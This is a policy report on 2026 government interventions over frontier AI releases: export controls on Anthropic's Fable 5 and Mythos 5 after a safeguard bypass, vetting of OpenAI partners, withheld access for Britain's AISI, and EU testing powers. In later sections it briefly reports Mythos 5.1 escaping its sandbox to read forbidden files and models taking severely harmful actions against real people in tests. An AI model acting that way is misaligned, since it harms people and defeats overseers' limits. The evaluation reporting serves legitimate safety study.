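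Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. Officials then told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Amodei argued over three phone calls that the method was narrow and not a serious threat. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

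At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The term covers foreign companies and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the requirement applied to customers abroad, many foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's engineers. The letter also threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

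Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days.

### Two accounts of the weakness

David Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the bypass as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix it. According to Fortune (2026), White House officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

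Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. It says Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the bypass led Fable 5 to a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had not previously indicated that it saw Fable as a national security threat.

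The two accounts of the timing could both be true. Officials may have pressed Amodei for hours on Friday without having given any warning before that day.

Anthropic's and the government's accounts conflict on how serious the weakness was, and Anthropic has published more evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models. Several models less capable than Fable 5 found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could produce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

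If that is right, the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a bypass that works on an easy task might also work on a harder one. Anthropic responds that it had set Fable's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's method bypassed the filters only for requests within that margin. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The government has not published anything that would let outsiders check either side's claim.

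Officials may have had other reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports that they suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. This suspicion would explain a ban on foreigners better than the bypass does, since an American criminal could use the bypass just as easily. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

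Others saw the order as retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made the denial harder to believe.

### What the government had tested

The US government had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that in the weeks before launch, US officials, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass them. It doesn't say how many of those hours were the US government's.

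After the order, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and an improved set. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's public reports were on hold at the time, so its own account is not available.

At a House hearing in July, members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about this. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS, which administers export controls, had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that such assessments were CAISI's job. It is still unclear what CAISI had concluded by 12 June. Either the government's testers missed something that Amazon found within days, or officials acted on a weakness that the testers would have considered minor. In both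 cases, early access did not protect Anthropic from a recall three days after launch.

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that they also don't need sign-off from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. The public learned the exact terms only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

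The letter cited two legal authorities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

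It is doubtful that either covers the use of a hosted model. A customer abroad sends a request and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The regulations let an American company give a foreigner in the United States the runnable form of a program, even though a skilled person could reconstruct the controlled source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of copying a model through its answers should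 not make every answer an export.

The scope was also odd, because Lutnick had used a rule about particular countries' spies to restrict every foreigner in the world.

Rozenshtein considers the authority at least plausible, because the regulations define "technology" broadly enough that it might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case that if a bypass might help foreign attackers, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. That is reasonable for a few days, but it becomes harder to defend as time passes unless someone is required to settle the argument.

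Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. In late July, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) still described the legal question as unsettled.

### Access returns in stages

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that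 Fable 5 remained restricted.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to selected partners, as Anthropic had always intended.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to make its technical staff available during tests. It said it would contribute computing power to government research and notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks.

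Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. Such a scale would have given Amodei and the officials specific criteria to debate on 12 June.

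### The request to OpenAI

By 25 June, two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The offices cited security concerns but no law, and OpenAI described its compliance as voluntary.

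The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected publicly, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer networks.

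OpenAI had already been previewing the model with the government for about a month, and had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. CAISI did more testing during the limited preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

In its own tests, OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest version, below the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Sol found bugs in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". Officials were therefore using Anthropic's Mythos as an informal threshold before the official one existed.

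OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks but did not describe them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Who chooses the partners

Until summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest cyber models early, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported that both companies would need government approval for their partner lists.

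Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was taking over these decisions, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One of them said the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week. A White House official said in response that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

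Later events are consistent with CNBC's report but don't confirm it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it in September. Anthropic had always restricted its Mythos models, so the short list of users alone is weak evidence for CNBC's report. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the company had earlier planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The restriction to American organisations therefore looks more like the government's preference than the company's.

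| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law, disputed |
| By 25 June | Two White House offices | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None cited |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | Exempted listed American organisations from the Mythos 5 licence | Export-control law |
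| 30 June | Commerce Department | Lifted the controls on both Anthropic models | Export-control law |
| 17 July (CNBC report) | White House | Took over approval of Glasswing and Daybreak partners, which it denies | None made public |

### Whether voluntary access has become licensing

Critics from both parties say the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, calls the system "informal" licensing without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the argument at greatest length. The argument has three premises: developers have good reason to fear consequences if they refuse the government, the government helps choose who gets early access, and the threshold for review is secret. The critics conclude that if all three are true, a developer effectively needs permission to release a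 powerful model, whatever the terms of the 2 June order.

Anthropic's experience is the main evidence of what can happen to a company that refuses. Within hours of Amodei's refusal to withdraw Fable 5, the company had lost both of its best models, while it was preparing to go public. Kessler, the head of export controls, was later asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they don't follow the order's path. That warning makes it hard to call the process voluntary.

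Some evidence weakens the case that companies are penalized for refusing the government access to their models. Anthropic had refused to withdraw a product after a security complaint, which ordinary product-safety law might also require, but it had not refused to share its models with the government. OpenAI was cooperating before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its conduct. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, the same day as GPT-5.6, with no publicly known testing agreement and no known penalty, though its model may not have worried anyone. The threat of a penalty for refusing is therefore credible for models with exceptional cyber abilities but unproven for other models.

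Government influence over the choice of partners is best documented for Mythos 5, because Lutnick's second letter had the approved list attached. OpenAI confirmed that it shared its partners' names with the government. For Glasswing and Daybreak since July, the public evidence comes mainly from anonymous sources cited by CNBC. Choosing early users is a smaller power than deciding whether a model may go on sale. For two weeks in June and July, however, the difference hardly mattered to OpenAI, because nobody outside the approved group could get GPT-5.6.

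The secret threshold makes it riskier to refuse review, because developers can't tell whether their models exceed it. The order lets them ask, but asking already involves the government. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had even less guidance, because there was no official threshold, even a secret one. Secrecy alone does not make the system a licence, since licensing systems usually have published rules.

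The White House rejects the critics' conclusion. An official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). The official pointed out that the 2 June order rules out mandatory licensing.

This is probably legally correct for GPT-5.6, since nobody has identified a rule that would have stopped OpenAI from releasing it on 26 June. But it doesn't describe what happened to Anthropic, which was under a licence requirement for foreign users for 18 days. Other officials and the companies also talked as if the government were granting permission. Lutnick wrote that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable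 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders before its public launch.

The critics' description is right for the most capable cyber models, at least for that summer, but too broad for frontier models in general, because the public record covers only two developers and a few weeks of restrictions. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, and no similar order against it is publicly known. The clearest test would be a developer declining a review of a model as capable as Mythos and releasing it anyway. No developer is known to have tried this, which is weak evidence that developers believe Kessler's warning.

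### Three remedies

Most of those involved wanted clearer rules. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process". In August, five Democratic senators demanded details of what they called the administration's "unpredictable approach" (Fortune (2026)).

One remedy is a law with standards and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but requiring it to disclose the restriction and defend it in court. Congress might also be allowed to overrule the restriction. Under such a law, Anthropic could have made the government produce its evidence. Mayer Brown describes a quicker step that needs no new law. BIS could publish the technical features that make a model subject to export controls, so that every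 developer faced the same rule. That would make the controls more predictable, but would not answer the objection that using a hosted model isn't an export.

A law also needs someone competent to judge the evidence. Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes that Congress build an independent review agency around CAISI. The agency would examine models for 30 days before release. If a serious threat emerged later, it would have 72 hours to conduct an emergency review and could then impose a temporary restriction. Someone independent would then have to validate the finding, and the restriction would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. Remedies would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring, while an acute threat could justify taking a model offline.

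Under this plan, a review that began on the evening of 12 June would have ended on 15 June. That is probably enough time to check whether other models could find the same flaws. If they could, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic trained its new filter.

Critics of such an agency expect industry to capture it. Rasser replies that the existing system is already more exposed to industry influence, since a private report from one company to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown of another company's product. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, public funding and published findings would help prevent capture. Money is a more immediate obstacle. CAISI has only about 30 staff, and the Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget.

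The third remedy is for the government to stop controlling access. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, want it to end export controls on deployed models, though they favour regulation at home. They argue that foreign customers who can lose an American model overnight will turn to Chinese ones, and that a ban on foreign nationals shuts many engineers at American laboratories out of their own work. As an example they cite the Chinese company Z.ai, which released an open model the day after the order. Z.ai can't have trained that model in a day, so the order affected its marketing at most. The worry that controls help Chinese competitors is still reasonable. Even Sacks, who had defended the June order, warned after the launch of Kimi K3 in July that America could lose the AI race if it bogged itself down with rules.

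Complete withdrawal would leave the government with no remedy if someone found a universal jailbreak for a model that can take over company networks. The events of June showed that alarmed officials will use whatever power is most readily available, so they would probably break a promise to stay out the next time they were alarmed. Rasser's combination of a technical agency and a narrow emergency power is the most convincing of the proposals because it allows a fast response to a real danger and limits how long a mistaken response can last.

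## Sharing models with more than one government

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so British ministers could only try to persuade US officials to change their minds.

### The models AISI missed

In one clear case, Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, to selected American organisations on 1 September without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) calls this the first time the company had bypassed AISI. That is true only of recent practice, since Anthropic also released Claude 3 in 2024 before AISI could test it. By 2026, British tests had become routine. For example, Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 included AISI's results from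 tests on simulated networks alongside the company's own.

OpenAI did share a model that week. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September.

The request may also have covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took Politico's report to refer to these models, but neither company confirmed this. They had been on sale for two days when Politico's report appeared, so AISI could by then have tested them as an ordinary customer. It would still have lost the chance to test them before launch, and perhaps to use versions with reduced safeguards.

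Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI is less certain than later accounts suggest. The company wrote that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access. This shows that the government had a say in who got the model, but not that it had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI. The Financial Times reported the exclusion more than two weeks before Politico reported the request.

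The July incident is another possible explanation. After AISI's agents acted against real people, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations, according to eWeek, and AISI paused its own riskiest ones. But AISI still tested Astra during its pause by simulating the outside world, and it could have tested Mythos 5.1 the same way.

eWeek points out another puzzle. Mythos 5 had also gone only to American organisations after the government's intervention in June, yet AISI was allowed to test it. The order of events may explain this. AISI first had Mythos 5 before its launch, when no restriction existed, and its July tests came after the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls. In between, the controls applied to any foreign person, which on the face of it included a foreign government's testers. Britain may therefore have lost access for 18 days in June without anyone remarking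 on it.

### Reasons and evidence

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the official justified the request "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

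The policy is consistent with the June executive order, which lets the US government have a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. A British institute could count as one of those partners. The policy is also consistent with AISI's test of Astra, if American agencies had finished their review in time. But the order does not forbid a developer from sharing a model with an ally, and nobody has cited a law that does.

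Securing American systems first is a good reason to delay giving a powerful hacking tool to foreign companies, because American defenders need time to find and fix their own weaknesses. It is a weaker reason to delay access for a foreign tester. AISI looks for ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer's fixes protect American users too. The administration could have argued that each additional tester is another place from which a model might leak, or that AISI had just lost control of its agents, but neither argument appears in the public accounts of the official's remarks.

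The evidence for the different parts of the story varies considerably.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI had no early access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's inference; Anthropic declined to comment |
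| OpenAI withheld a model | None; OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House withdrew the request | A report in the Telegraph |

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, describes Politico's two sources as a person familiar with the matter and the senior official. The British confirmation makes it very likely that the White House made the request, but does not establish when it first did so or whether it named particular models.

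### How access returned

The British government said little in public. When the Financial Times asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office answered only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, but it is not publicly known whether they discussed AISI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the administration privately.

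On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico had not named Google DeepMind as a recipient of the request, so the request may have been wider than first reported, or the Telegraph may have listed every company that normally shares models with AISI. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

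Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. If the gap in access began with Mythos 5.1's release, it lasted at least 40 days, and AISI must have lacked the model for some time before that. No public report confirms that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

There are signs that the reversal was real. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its system card has a section on AISI's testing, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The section is in the chapter on alignment, so it does not show whether AISI also tested the model's cyber abilities before launch. By then Anthropic had also expanded the programmes through which outside organisations can apply to use Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

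The gap mattered even though other outsiders examined Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's system card reports that an external partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Anthropic also simulated the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people in July. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of those runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had discovered the original behaviour and was well placed to check the improvement, but it could not do so before the new model went to customers.

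### Institutes in other countries

Unlike Britain's AISI, most national institutes have never had much access to models before release, and several do quite different work.

| Country | Body | Established | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming; coordination between ministries and with industry |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Research on testing, based at Nanyang Technological University; leads joint tests in many languages |
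| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Evaluation and policy research, inside a state electronics research institute |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Government and university research on AI risks |
| France | INESIA | January 2025 | Coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Research shared among universities and other partners |
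| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Links Chinese universities and laboratories, and represents them abroad |

The word "institute" covers very different organisations. INESIA has no legal existence separate from the bodies it coordinates, and India's institute is a hub for work done elsewhere. China's association is a network of existing groups, some of which test models themselves. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, much of it for research grants. That is about C$10 million a year, compared with £66 million a year for AISI.

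None of the seven appears to have announced a test of an unreleased foreign model, and none had Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it alarmed governments. Japan is probably the closest to regular cooperation. Its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, but a memorandum can cover joint research and information sharing without including access to any model before release.

Some of these countries have their own developers, such as Mistral AI in France, Cohere in Canada and several large technology companies in South Korea. Their institutes could learn to test unreleased models by working with these companies, though they would learn little about the strongest American systems. American companies are very unlikely to give a Chinese body early access because China's developers are their closest rivals.

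### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union said they intended to connect their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union (through its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some members, such as Australia and Kenya, did not yet have an institute. India and China were not members.

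The network was meant to help governments agree on how to test advanced AI and to share research and guidance. It has no authority over developers or its own members, and joining it does not entitle a country to access any company's models. An institute that receives a model under its own agreement usually has to keep the details confidential, including from the other institutes.

In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped "institutes" and also "safety", which Britain and the United States had removed from the names of their own bodies earlier that year. The new name was also more accurate, because the network's most substantial work had been on methods of measurement.

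Most of that work consisted of three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot for the November 2024 meeting. Testers assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and on tasks in several languages. Because Meta had published the weights, every participant could use the same model without negotiating access.

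Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. Another AI model marked each answer, and human speakers of the language checked the marks.

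The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a model that refused a request in English might not refuse it in another language. The reliability of the automatic marker also varied. This is a serious problem for an institute that wants to test quickly, because a wrong mark can make a weak safeguard look strong. Translation also caused difficulties, since a literal version of a prompt may not match anything a local user would ask. Participants recommended adapting prompts to the local culture and giving human markers clearer instructions.

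The third exercise, published in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best. An agent's score depends heavily on its tools and other test settings, and the British and American institutes had already got different results for o1 in 2024.

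None of the three exercises appears to have used an unreleased model. This let every member take part, but it also meant the network practised on models whose developers had already decided to release them. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the United States, whose institute has the best access to American developers.

The network is still a forum for discussing methods, such as the best practice on evaluation planned for its July 2026 meeting. Only Britain and the United States produced the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that month, and each country still negotiates its own access to models. If the G20 takes up Burnham's proposal for international standards, the network's experience would be useful because its members have learned in practice which parts of a test are hard to standardise.

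### The choice for countries without a leading developer

A country without a leading developer can try to test new models itself, rely on an ally's results, or wait until a model is on sale. Most such countries will need a mix of these.

A government that tests models itself can answer its own questions, such as whether a model would help someone attack the software that runs its power grid. It also gains officials who can judge what companies and allies tell it. But AISI's experience suggests that building this ability takes years and scarce specialists, and that developers need a reason to cooperate. A new institute with 20 staff would have less to offer developers than AISI does, and each extra tester adds to the risk of a leak.

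Relying on an ally is much cheaper, and governments already do it with other dangerous products. Medicine regulators, for example, often accept each other's factory inspections. This works when the ally is competent and candid, and when the product is the same in both countries. It can also go wrong, as it did when regulators around the world largely relied on the American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX, which had a dangerous fault in its flight-control software. After a second crash in March 2019, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

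A country that relies on an ally's testing also needs the ally to share its results. The American institute had stopped publishing reports on American models in June 2026, so a country depending on its public findings would have learned almost nothing about those models that autumn. A country depending on Britain would have had no government test of Mythos 5.1 to read when the model was released, and would also have been exposed to a dispute it had no part in.

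A government that waits for a model's release doesn't have to negotiate with the developer. It can buy access like anyone else, and if the weights are public, it can examine the model more deeply than most government testers can examine a closed one. But if the model is closed, the government tests it with the same safeguards customers get, and may be unable to measure what the model can do without them. Criminals also get the model on the same day as the government. Testing after release is still useful for deciding whether public bodies should use a model, or for warning local companies about a weakness.

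Studying what developers publish costs even less. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula in Norway compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how open and verifiable they were. It did not test the models. A small country can do this for every major release and find claims that lack evidence, but it cannot find dangers that the developer missed or left out.

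Language is the best reason for even a small country to do some tests itself. An American or British institute is unlikely to check carefully whether a model's safeguards work in Telugu or Kiswahili, and the network's second exercise showed that results in English are a poor substitute for testing in other languages. These tests require native speakers more than secret facilities, and most of them can be done on released models.

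### Arguments for and against pooling

The most practical argument for pooling tests is that it saves time. If US agencies used their full 30 days with a model and a British test of 20 working days followed, the two would take about 58 days. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, and Mythos 5.2 69 days after that. If ten institutes each took 20 working days in turn, testing would last about 40 weeks, and the model would be obsolete before the last institute finished. The institutes could all test at once, but then the developer would have to support ten teams in the weeks before a launch.

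Developers already deal with overlapping tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists separate cyber evaluations by the American institute, by AISI and by the private firm Irregular.

Pooling can also make results more precise. If a model fails a dangerous task 10 times at each of two institutes, combining the attempts lowers the 95% upper bound on its true success rate from 26% to 14%. Combining them is valid only if both institutes used the same version of the model, the same tools and the same computing budget, which is why the network's work on test settings matters.

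Yet some duplication is valuable. If any one team has a 60% chance of finding a flaw in a safeguard, one team will miss it 40% of the time, but two teams working independently will both miss it only 16% of the time. The benefit shrinks if they use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. Institutes therefore have reason to keep their own methods for attacking safeguards, while standardising tests of a model's abilities so that results can be compared.

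Dividing the tests between governments can also help. In 2025 the United States tested ChatGPT Agent's security and Britain tested its biological safeguards, which was more useful to OpenAI than if both had tested the same thing.

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to overcome when governments pool their testing. A government may refuse to show even a close ally the classified information behind some of its tests. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have long-standing arrangements for sharing intelligence, so they should find it easier to exchange results with one another. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and India are outside that group, although each has security ties with some of the five members.

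A government that cannot share its evidence about a model can still tell an ally whether it considers the model dangerous, but the ally then has no way to check that judgment for mistakes. To detect cheating by the model, a faulty set-up or too little computing power, the ally's institute would need the test settings and at least some records of what the model did. Developers would also have to allow this, since their confidentiality terms may forbid an institute to pass the records on.

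The American and British governments also have commercial interests in the companies whose models they test. A third country therefore has reason to value a result more when it comes from two governments with different interests, or when the country's own staff took part in the test.

Formal mutual reliance, where governments accept each other's tests in place of their own, looks premature for dangerous abilities because the institutes have no agreed pass mark and not even Britain and the United States use the same tasks. A more modest agreement could still save a good deal of work. The partners could decide who tests what, run the tests during the same weeks, and share their test settings as well as their scores. They could also promise to warn one another if they lose access to a model. In September 2026, such a warning would have let Britain's partners know that nobody at AISI had examined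 Mythos 5.1, eight days before the Financial Times reported it.

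## Laws and bills that make access compulsory

Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI because no British law required the company to share it. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to heavily fine a developer that refuses it access to a general-purpose AI model on the European market. China goes further and requires a government assessment before many AI services can launch publicly, though this is mainly a check for banned content. American and British politicians have repeatedly proposed compulsory testing, but neither country appears to have enacted it by early December 2026.

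### What the EU can demand

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, checks whether they comply.

The Commission would normally start by requesting documents. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) sets out its power to ask for the technical records that the Act makes developers keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to make such a request.

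The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the developer's documents did not settle this, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Before making that request, the AI Office can choose to discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with the company.

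Article 92 mentions access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Testers would learn fairly little about a frontier model from source code alone, since its abilities lie in the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, specifies that access can also include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access can extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed and require the developer to switch off logs that would record the testers' actions.

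On paper, this is more than any government tester is known to have had with a closed model.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it has to consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could count against the private testers with the most experience of frontier models, who gained much of it by working for the developers. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

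The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

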